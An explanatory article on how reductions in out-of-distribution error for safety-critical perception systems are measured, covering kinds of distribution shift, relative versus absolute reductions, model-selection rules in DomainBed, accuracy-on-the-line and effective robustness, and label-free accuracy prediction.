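# Out-of-distribution error reduction in safety-critical perception: how such gains are measured and what they do and do not show

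## What an out-of-distribution error rate is and what a 20 percent reduction means

A perception system uses sensor data to identify things in the world, such as a stop sign, a tumour in a tissue slide, or a person standing next to a robot arm. Nearly all such systems now rely on machine learning. Engineers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and adjust a model until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The model often makes more errors once it is used in a car, clinic or factory, where the light, cameras, patients or objects may differ from those in the examples. Researchers have proposed many methods for limiting this increase. Papers and companies often summarise the benefit as a single percentage, such as a 20 percent reduction in errors under changed conditions.

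*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Buyers and regulators of these systems want to know whether fewer errors on a test mean fewer errors, and less harm, in use. They can't determine this from the percentage reduction alone, because that figure depends on which changed conditions the testers chose and how they counted errors.

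### Training distribution, domain and shifted test set

The training distribution is the process that produced the training examples, including how often each kind of scene, camera and patient appears. A new image from the same process is *in-distribution* (ID). An image is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from sources or conditions that the training data did not cover, or covered in different proportions. *Distribution shift* is the mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on.

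The out-of-distribution (OOD) error rate is the share of wrong outputs a model gives on a *shifted test set*, which is labelled data that differ from the training data in a stated way, such as images from another hospital or images taken at night. For the ordinary error rate, testers instead use a random part of the original data that they set aside before training. A model has a separate OOD error rate for each shifted test set.

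Many shifted test sets rest on a division into *domains*, groups of data with a common origin. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which each example carries an input, a right answer and a domain. For tissue slides the domain is the hospital (there are five), and for wildlife photographs it is the camera (there are 323). They write the training distribution as a mixture:

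P(train) = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₙPₙ

P₁ is the distribution of data in domain 1, and q₁ is that domain's share of the training data. The test distribution has the same form but different shares. An unseen domain, such as a new hospital, has a share of zero in training and more than zero in the test. If every test domain also occurred in training, only the shares have changed.

A shift does not always raise the error rate. For their benchmark, Koh and colleagues looked for datasets with a large gap between ID and OOD performance and left out candidates without one, including a set of driving images split by location. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing remedies, but it can't be used to estimate how often a change of place or camera raises the error rate.

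Whether an input counts as OOD also depends on what it is compared with. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish between what the model has learned and the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the developers designed the system and argue that it is safe. Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign with only a few training images is inside it but still OOD for the model. A single error rate over both signs would mix product failures, such as an error on the rare European sign, with errors in conditions the manufacturer never claimed the system could handle.

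No sharp line separates familiar from unfamiliar data either. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that the field has no agreed, precise definition of OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) illustrates the difficulty by comparing two cases. A picture of a dinosaur is clearly OOD for a classifier that has no dinosaur class. But when a picture of a familiar object is distorted a little more at each step, accuracy declines along the way, and whoever builds the test set has to decide at which step "OOD" begins.

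### Four kinds of shift

The appearance of the inputs can change while the right answers stay the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. This is called *covariate shift*, in which the distribution p(x) of images x changes but p(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer given the image, does not. Hodge and colleagues list causes that include blurred cameras, fog heavier than the designers foresaw, and a car designed for American roads being used in Britain. Better training may not remove all of the added error because, as the National Academies committee points out, darkness, rain and snow can make the visual signal itself ambiguous.

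Prevalence is the share of cases in which the condition or object sought is present, and it can change even if individual cases look the same as before. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is rare, and then used in winter. This is *label shift*, in which p(y) changes while p(x|y), here the appearance of sick and healthy lungs, stays the same. Even if the model still misses the same fraction of sick patients and wrongly flags the same fraction of healthy ones, its overall error rate changes with the season, and so does the chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia.

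A change in the mix of subgroups, or *subpopulation shift*, affects the total error in the same way, with groups of inputs in place of answers. Standard training minimises the average error over the training data. According to the National Academies, this tends to produce more errors on rare cases and fewer on common ones, so the total error rises if the rare cases become common. Accuracy can differ widely between groups. In one test by Koh and colleagues, a model correctly classified land use in 55.3 percent of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8 percent of those from Africa. If images from Africa made up a larger share of the test, the total error would rise even if the images from each region looked the same as before.

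Finally, the input may show something for which the model has no class. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) call this *semantic shift* in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. Their example is a driving model that was trained to recognize cars and is shown a deer. None of the model's classes is correct, so it should reject the input.

Authors draw these boundaries differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines "feature shift" to include both new classes and familiar classes with a new look, such as drawings of dogs for a model trained on photographs. Some authors reserve the term OOD for new classes, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes, while others extend it to style and context. Hodge and colleagues add *concept shift*, in which the definition of a label changes, so the correct answer for the same image changes too. A real change of setting often combines several kinds of shift.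 For example, the American car in Britain encounters different road layouts, different proportions of vehicle types and some signs it has no class for.

### Answering correctly and noticing the unfamiliar

The phrase "OOD error" is ambiguous, as the deer example shows. A system can fail on unfamiliar input by giving the wrong answer or by not noticing that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers call answering correctly on shifted data *OOD generalization* and flagging unfamiliar inputs *OOD detection*. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses "OOD error" to mean wrong answers. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) covers flagging and excludes methods for answering correctly.

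Bai and colleagues measured both abilities on the same models and found that a model could detect unfamiliar images well but classify distorted ones poorly. They used 25,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as familiar data. They added an unlabelled mixture of 40 percent clothing images, 30 percent distorted digits and 30 percent ordinary digits to represent what a model encounters in use. They then trained a model on this data with an earlier method called WOODS. Its detector mistook only 0.194 percent of the clothing images for digits, but its classifier misread 11.9 percent of the distorted digits, compared with 2.1 percent of the ordinary ones.

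WOODS misclassified distorted digits because its training objective rewards the model for flagging as much of the unlabelled mixture as possible, and that mixture includes distorted digits. Training therefore lowered the model's scores for every digit on those images, until the scores no longer singled out the right one. SCONE, the method of Bai and colleagues, requires a margin between ordinary digits and the boundary beyond which the detector flags an image. The margin also keeps scores high for images that resemble ordinary digits. The error on distorted digits fell by 71 percent, to 3.49 percent, and the share of clothing images the detector missed fell by 91 percent, to 0.017 percent. Either figure could be reported as the reduction in "OOD error". Both come from a small, simple dataset, and the unlabelled training mixture contained the same kinds of shift as the test, an advantage that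 a system in the field may not have.

An alarm on a car in the snow can count as a success in one test and an error in another, because researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag familiar classes whose appearance has changed. Bai and colleagues count it as an error because the object is still a car. Most detection research likewise targets new classes, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), but some researchers want the system to reject familiar classes with a changed appearance too, because accuracy on them usually drops. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives night-time deployment as a case where such a warning is necessary.

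A detector also cannot replace correct answers. When it raises an alarm, the system has no answer, and something else must take over. It also misses some new objects. The National Academies committee explains that a neural network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it can fail to distinguish a new object from known ones when they differ in some other respect.

### Absolute and relative reduction

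Let e₀ be the error rate of the baseline (the model used for comparison) and e₁ the error rate of the new model on the same test set.

Absolute reduction = e₀ − e₁ (in percentage points)

Relative reduction = (e₀ − e₁) / e₀ (in percent)

A 20 percent relative reduction in error rate does not show how many errors were avoided or how many remain. A fall from 30 to 24 percent is a relative reduction of 20 percent (6/30) and an absolute reduction of 6 points. A fall from 1 to 0.8 percent is also a relative reduction of 20 percent (0.2/1), but an absolute reduction of 0.2 points. Over 10,000 images, the first improvement avoids 600 errors and leaves 2,400, while the second avoids 20 and leaves 80.

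Reports do not always state whether an improvement is relative or in percentage points. On a distorted version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Bai and colleagues raised accuracy from 52.76 to 84.69 percent and called this a "direct 31.93% improvement", which is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the error fell by 68 percent, from 47.24 to 15.31 percent, and accuracy rose by 61 percent.

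### The error in use as a weighted sum

A single error rate on a mixed test set is an average over conditions. Suppose condition i makes up a share wᵢ of the inputs, and the model errs on a fraction eᵢ of the inputs in that condition. The total error is then

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

with shares that add up to 1. Now take a driving camera and three conditions: night, rain and roadworks. A new model makes fewer errors than the old one at night and in rain, and more at roadworks.

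| | Night | Rain | Roadworks | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the old model | 20% | 30% | 40% | |
| Error of the new model | 14% | 22% | 50% | |
| Shares in the test set | 50% | 40% | 10% | 26% old, 20.8% new |
| Shares on another route | 20% | 20% | 60% | 34% old, 37.2% new |

On the test set, the old model's total error rate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 26 percent. The new model's is 0.5 × 14 + 0.4 × 22 + 0.1 × 50 = 20.8 percent. The difference of 5.2 points is 20 percent of 26. On a route with 20 percent night, 20 percent rain and 60 percent roadworks, the same two models have total error rates of 34 and 37.2 percent, so the new model's error is about 9 percent higher. Only the mix of conditions causes this reversal, because each model's error rate within each condition stays the same.

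The new model's error rate is 6 points lower at night and 8 points lower in rain, but 10 points higher at roadworks. If night and rain keep their original ratio of five to four, the two models have the same overall error rate when roadworks make up about 41 percent of the inputs. A fleet that meets roadworks in one image out of ten or twenty would see fewer errors with the new model. Operators can repeat this calculation for their own mix of conditions only if they have the error rate for each condition, not just the total.

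If the error rate had fallen by 20 percent in each of the three conditions, the total would fall by 20 percent whatever the mix of conditions. If the error rate falls in every condition but by different amounts, the total reduction lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The total can rise only if the new model does worse in at least one condition. All of this assumes that "night" in the test is as hard as night on the road, which requires separate evidence because reweighting the test results can't establish it.

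Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the same sum to estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They take the shares from the *operational profile*, a software engineering term for how often each kind of input occurs in use, and they divide the conditions finely, into 62,500 cells in a toy problem with two-dimensional points. They point out that ordinary accuracy testing implicitly assumes the test set is a fair sample of the operational profile. Developers often collect balanced data instead, so that the model does well on every category, and the test shares then differ from those in real use. In practice both the shares and the error rates are estimates, and the uncertainty in each carries over into the total.

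One response is to judge a model by its worst domain instead of its average, as Koh and colleagues typically do for shifts in the mix of subgroups. In the driving example, the worst domain is roadworks, where the error rises by a quarter, from 40 to 50 percent, on the same test set where the average error falls by a fifth. However, a rare and harmless condition can decide the result under this rule. The National Academies committee proposes varying the mix instead, using datasets divided into scenarios and a requirement that must hold across a range of shares for those scenarios.

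Any reported reduction depends on at least six choices: the shifted test set, the baseline, the metric, the weighting of conditions, the method for selecting the final model, and the number of training runs. The number of runs matters because the same training recipe produces a different model each time.

### From a perception error to harm

A wrong output can injure someone only if something acts on it. Hodge and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Perception belongs to the understand stage, and the later stages can reduce an error's effect or pass the error on. In an example from the National Academies report, a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again from closer.

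Errors that count equally in an error rate can have very different consequences. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) contrast dangerous errors, such as a classifier labelling a red traffic light green, with errors that only affect performance, such as labelling a green light red. They use fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures make the whole system fail.

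Differences in the severity of errors can reverse a comparison, just as a change of mix can. The National Academies committee defines risk as the product of harm and probability. On the original test mix of night, rain and roadworks, the new model makes 6.2 fewer errors per 100 inputs at night and in rain combined, and one more at roadworks. If an error at roadworks, with people on foot near the lane, does more than 6.2 times the harm of an error elsewhere, the new model poses the greater risk despite making 20 percent fewer errors.

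An error rate over separate images also does not measure delays in recognizing an object. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies report, its perception system had switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Such an error rate also treats each image as independent, whereas Sinha and colleagues stress that a moving robot's inputs are related over time. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image out of five would miss ten in a row about once in ten million tries. Long runs of misses are more likely than that because the same darkness affects consecutive images.

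George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97 percent reliability, while safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. An ordinary image test set is far too small to measure a rate that low. Pappas therefore wants safety filters and guardrails around every machine-learning component in these systems. With a filter in place, harm comes from the errors that get past it, and a 20 percent cut in all errors may remove many of those or none.

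## General image benchmarks: published gains re-tested under equal conditions

Most papers that introduce a method for lowering the OOD error rate test it on public collections of photographs, drawings and digits. They typically compare its accuracy with that of earlier methods. If the networks, training images or amount of tuning differ between methods, the gain may come from those differences rather than from the new method. Several groups have therefore re-run published methods under equal conditions.

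### Nine algorithms in one testbed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of algorithms for *domain generalization*, the task of training a model on several domains so that it predicts correctly on an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed, and compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. One was standard training on the pooled images from all training domains, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). The other eight each add a step to handle differences between domains. For example, Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, and CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain.

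The datasets include PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes), Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from cameras in different places) and Rotated MNIST (handwritten digits turned by up to 75 degrees). For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm's hyperparameters, the values a developer fixes before training, such as the step size. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

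Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that standard training, with no special robustness method, beat the best published average on all four datasets where they compared the two. It reached 85.7 percent accuracy on PACS, against 84.5, and 67.5 percent on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, against 65.5. The Office-Home difference is a relative reduction in error of about 6 percent. They suspect that the causes were a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work used ResNet-18), stronger random alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data.

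Under the same conditions, none of the nine algorithms exceeded the average accuracy of standard training by more than one percentage point. Differences on single datasets were larger. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from two domains, gained 1.5 points on Office-Home, while Group DRO lost 7.5 points on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs and drawings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim to have refuted the earlier work, since some of the eight methods might improve with the same care. But their result means that a gain over a weak baseline is poor evidence for a method.

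### Three rules for choosing the final model

Twenty settings produce twenty models, and the developer has to pick one. This is hard in domain generalization because the developer has no labelled images from the new domain. DomainBed includes three rules for choosing.

Under *training-domain validation*, the developer sets aside 20 percent of each training domain, trains on the rest, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data. This method assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.

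*Leave-one-domain-out* selection simulates the shift to a new domain. For each setting, the developer holds out each training domain in turn, trains a model on the others, and measures its accuracy on the held-out domain. The developer then picks the setting with the highest average accuracy and retrains with it on all the training domains. This method assumes that the new domain comes from the same wider population of domains as the training domains.

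*Test-domain validation*, or oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one accuracy check per hyperparameter setting, 20 in all, and trained every model for the same number of steps. They included this method for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

The average accuracy of standard training changed by up to 5.1 points with the rule alone:

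| Selection rule | Standard training, seven datasets | Standard training without Colored MNIST | Standard training on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 69.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 68.9% | 70.7% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Raising accuracy from 63.8 to 68.9 percent cuts the error rate by 14 percent in relative terms, with the same algorithm and the same data. Most of this reduction comes from Colored MNIST, a set of digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Without that dataset, the three averages are within about two points of each other. The selection rule can still matter a great deal on natural images. On the wildlife photographs, standard training scored 47.2 percent under training-domain validation and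 52.7 percent under the oracle.

Colored MNIST also shows that a selection rule can create a reported gain. Under oracle selection, IRM makes 28 percent fewer errors than standard training (error rates of 29.8 and 41.5 percent). The two methods perform about the same under training-domain validation, the only one of the three rules that needs neither extra training runs nor test labels.

Oracle selection inflates a gain because it uses information that the developer will not have once the system is deployed. The labelled test images show which settings suit this domain, but the next hospital or city may need different ones. The comparison is even less fair if only the new method is tuned this way. Luck adds to the inflation when developers choose settings and report accuracy on the same images. If the measured accuracies of 20 equally good models have a standard deviation of one point, the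 best will score about 1.9 points above the average by chance. DomainBed avoids this by using separate images for choosing and reporting. Its oracle figures may be too low in some cases, since 20 tries may miss the best settings.

A team that can label some images from the new site may use them, but it should then compare its method with a baseline trained on the same labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that someone who wants to classify cartoons would do best to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

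Information about the test domain can also reach a model before training starts. Most DomainBed models start from weights already trained on other images, a step called *pretraining*. The test domain is supposed to be unseen, but *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the usual definition of the task does not cover pretrained weights.

### The same exercise with several kinds of input

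Six years later, Dong, Li and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare standard training with eight specialised methods on six datasets, using training-domain validation throughout. The tasks were recognising actions, diagnosing faults in electric motors from vibration and sound, and judging sentiment from video, audio and text.

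The paper concludes that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over standard training. That fits the sentiment task, where the best method raised accuracy from 65.63 to 66.60 percent, but it fits the motor task less well, where a method called MOOSA raised average accuracy from 69.90 to 78.23 percent, a relative reduction in error of 28 percent. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. Its mean accuracy was 1.0 to 8.3 points higher than that of standard training in all ten comparisons that used several training domains. Two other methods, CMRF and JAT, also did better than standard training in all ten. This is better evidence of progress than DomainBed found for single images.

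However, neither the size of the gain nor the ranking of methods carries over from one task to another. On video and audio from kitchens, a method called MBCD came first, at 64.87 percent against 59.78 for standard training. On the motors it came last, at 69.14 percent, slightly below standard training. Even MOOSA was right only 51 percent of the time in the hardest of the four motor conditions, compared with 99.8 percent for a model trained on data from that condition.

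### Accuracy on the line

DomainBed's standard training did well out of distribution largely through techniques that improve ordinary accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how closely in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are related, using more than 3,000 models. They trained many kinds of models on the same data, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on an ordinary test set and a shifted one. They then plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

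Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so a straight trend on an ordinary plot would have to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore stretched both axes with the *probit* transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve. Fifty percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 97.7 percent becomes about 2. On these axes the points often lie close to a line:

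Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The fit is measured by R², which is 1 when all points lie exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection that imitates the original | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) | ImageNet-V2, a new collection that imitates the original | 0.996 | 219 |
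| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without pretraining | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Longer training, more data of the same kind and different hyperparameters moved models along the line and rarely off it.

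The line shows how a model's OOD error can fall without the model becoming more robust than its ID accuracy predicts. Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with 80 percent ID accuracy then has an OOD accuracy of 63.4 percent, or an error rate of 36.6 percent. If ordinary improvements raise its ID accuracy to 85.2 percent, its OOD error falls to 29.3 percent, a 20 percent reduction. The model really does make fewer errors, but it would be wrong to credit a special robustness technique for this, or to expect the technique to add the same gain to a model that is already more accurate.

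The correlation was weak for CIFAR-10 images with added random (Gaussian) noise and for one way of splitting the wildlife photographs. The scatter was widest for the WILDS benchmark's tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. Among models with 95 percent ID accuracy, accuracy on those slides ranged from about 50 percent, which guessing would achieve on this two-class task, to about 95 percent.

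### Effective robustness

If ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, a robustness method should be judged by what it adds to the prediction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this addition *effective robustness*:

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Here β is the OOD accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts for a given ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with one model that falls from 80 percent on the ordinary test to 75 percent on the shifted test, and another that falls from 90 to 76 percent. The line from the example above predicts OOD accuracies of 63.4 and 78.3 percent, so the less accurate model has an effective robustness of +11.6 points and the more accurate one −2.3 points.

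The model with the negative score would still make slightly fewer errors on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, *relative robustness*, which is a model's OOD accuracy with the method minus its OOD accuracy without it. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, some models are trained on images with tiny alterations designed to fool them, so that they learn to resist such alterations. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points above the trend, but among the ResNet-50 models, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by 8.5 points on average.

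The study covers 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. It separates *synthetic* shifts, in which researchers alter existing images with noise, blur or artificial fog, from *natural* shifts, in which they collect unaltered images differently. Robustness to synthetic shifts led to little or no robustness to natural ones, and most of the robustness techniques gave no effective robustness on the natural test sets. A safety case that cites lower error on artificially altered images, a common test for driving systems too, therefore needs separate confirmation on unaltered images.

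Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, although the gains were small and inconsistent. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend, and one trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above it. More images alone were evidently not enough, since a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below the trend.

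How testers choose the shifted images can also distort the trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score near chance on the set, and accuracy climbs steeply for models that surpass it. A large fall in error on such a set partly reflects this filtering, and is weak evidence of how often the new model would err on unfiltered photographs.

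### Do these benchmarks contain shifts that expose shortcuts?

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn that any animal on grass is a cow. Such a model should do well on ordinary tests and badly on shifted ones, but accuracy on the line seems to suggest that this rarely happens.

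In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy comes from the choice of test sets. Suppose one model recognises animals by shape alone and is right 85 percent of the time on any background. A second model also uses the background, and is right 98 percent of the time when the background fits the animal and 60 percent when it does not.

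| Share of images with a fitting background | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data) | 85% | 96.1% |
| 80% (a mild shift) | 85% | 90.4% |
| 20% (a shift that breaks the shortcut) | 85% | 67.6% |

On the mildly shifted test, the model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy. The ranking reverses only when fewer than about 66 percent of the images have a fitting background. A benchmark with only fitting backgrounds therefore cannot be used to identify which model ignores the background, and will favour the one that depends on it. Training-domain validation would also choose that model.

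Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on shortcut features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the widely used datasets they examined still display the line, and they call these datasets *misspecified*, meaning unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI, the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, and the team recommends choosing benchmarks without the line and not averaging results over datasets. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging over mixed examples can itself produce the line.

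Another possible explanation for the DomainBed result is that the eight specialised methods failed to beat standard training because, on most of the seven datasets, models lost no accuracy by using the shortcuts that some of these methods are designed to remove. IRM had its one large advantage on Colored MNIST, the dataset built around a shortcut, but only with oracle selection. A better benchmark would therefore not by itself give developers a method they could use.

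A shift that exposes shortcuts removes the line, but the line can also be missing for other reasons. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, random noise also weakened the correlation, which they attribute to how noise changes the statistical spread of the images.

### The case for general accuracy

A developer could reasonably conclude from the same experiments that effort should go into better general models instead. Larger networks, more varied data and careful tuning helped on many datasets at once, whereas the specialised methods in DomainBed helped on some and hurt on others. A team can also measure ordinary accuracy with the data it already has. For satellite images, ordinary accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy in the worst-performing region several years later. Miller and colleagues conclude that improving ID performance reliably improves OOD performance where the linear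 trend between them holds, though they leave open whether this is the best way to improve it.

Salaudeen and colleagues do not dispute that such gains occur, but they disagree about which shifts a system will meet. If new sites differ from the old ones mainly in ways that leave the useful features intact, general accuracy is the better guide, and a benchmark full of shortcuts that fail would lead developers to give up accuracy for protection they seldom need. If a shortcut fails at some sites, the model that is most accurate on the old data may be the most dangerous at those sites. Developers need to know what varies between their own sites, which the shape of a benchmark plot can't tell them. In safety-critical work, even a rare case where the more accurate model does worse may matter more than the average.

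General improvements in models have not eliminated the drop in accuracy on new test images. All the ordinary models that Taori and colleagues tested were less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet test set, although people do about equally well on both.

### When the training data already cover the test

Very large training sets have strengthened the case for general accuracy but made it harder to assess. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from web images and their captions. Models of this kind score far better than earlier ones on sketches and paintings, which used to count as OOD because ImageNet models trained almost entirely on photographs. But the web contains many sketches and paintings, so they may not be OOD for models like CLIP.

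Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of web images, as natural, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous. With classifiers trained on these labels, they sorted about 200 million images and found that at least 7.9 percent, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and, for comparison, on 57 million images drawn at random from the whole collection.

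On test sets cleaned of images from the wrong domain, the model trained on natural images recognised 17.81 percent of the renditions, and the model trained on the random mixture recognised 39.58 percent. On natural test images, the first model was slightly more accurate, at 39.72 percent against 36.99 percent. The mixture lowered the error on renditions by 26 percent in relative terms because it included renditions. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions had much the same effect, raising accuracy on renditions to 40.78 percent.

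Removing copies of the test images from the training data does not solve the problem. An earlier study by some of the same researchers deleted near-duplicates and found that CLIP still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that at least 6.4 percent of the images in that pruned set were still renditions, so the training data still contained images in the style of the test set.

A buyer benefits from a model trained on the relevant conditions, and broad training data may be the simplest way to get one. But the high score doesn't show how well the model would handle conditions missing from the data. For example, a factory with an unusual sensor can't conclude from CLIP's success on sketches that it would work on the sensor's images. Some learning does transfer between natural images and renditions, since models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given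 accuracy.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* to test models on distortions that web-scale datasets do not already cover. They argue that ImageNet-C, the standard set of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded ImageNet photographs, no longer does this because such images are common online. LAION-C instead uses six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, another covers it with stickers, and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines. The test has 16 broad classes, five levels of distortion strength and more than 130,000 images.

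To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues compared image features and found that LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION on a standard distance measure, while ImageNet-C was about 40 units away. They also cite the lower accuracy on LAION-C, which is weaker evidence because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. One large model correctly identified 99.8 percent of undistorted images, 45.2 percent of the mosaics and 24.6 percent of the images with stickers. After extra training on the same distortions, it correctly identified 80.6 percent of the mosaics and 67.4 percent of the images with stickers. This training cut the error on stickers by 57 percent, but reporting that figure as OOD progress would be misleading because the model had trained on the kind of image in the test.

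The results nevertheless support the case for general improvement. Nineteen people classified the same kinds of images in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best of 58 vision models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, and were far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and uneven brightness. People still did better when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. A few years earlier, humans had easily outperformed models on distorted images. Li and colleagues take the change as a sign that the best models now handle unexpected input better, beyond the effect of having seen more of it. The models and the people often misclassified different images, so a human supervisor may not be able to foresee where a model with a human-level score will fail. Skill with mosaics and stickers also may not carry over to fog, worn lenses or a new scanner, since little synthetic robustness carried over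 in the earlier ImageNet study.

### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

A hospital or factory usually has plenty of images from its own site but few labels for them. Several algorithms try to estimate a model's accuracy from the images alone, so that the site would not have to rely on someone else's benchmark. One, called ATC, uses labelled ID data to set a threshold on the model's confidence, then takes the share of new images above the threshold as the predicted accuracy. Another measures how often different models give the same answer, since agreement between models often rises and falls with their accuracy.

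In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such algorithms on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared the models' predicted and true rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. They counted an algorithm as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Shifted test set | ATC | Agreement between models | Effective algorithms out of ten |
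|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| NICO++, objects on changed backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.932 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, the subgroup of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

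The algorithms worked best on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had used most often to test them. They did much worse on several natural shifts, including both medical ones. A negative correlation between predicted and actual accuracy is worse than no prediction, because a hospital that relied on the predictions would tend to pick the less accurate models.

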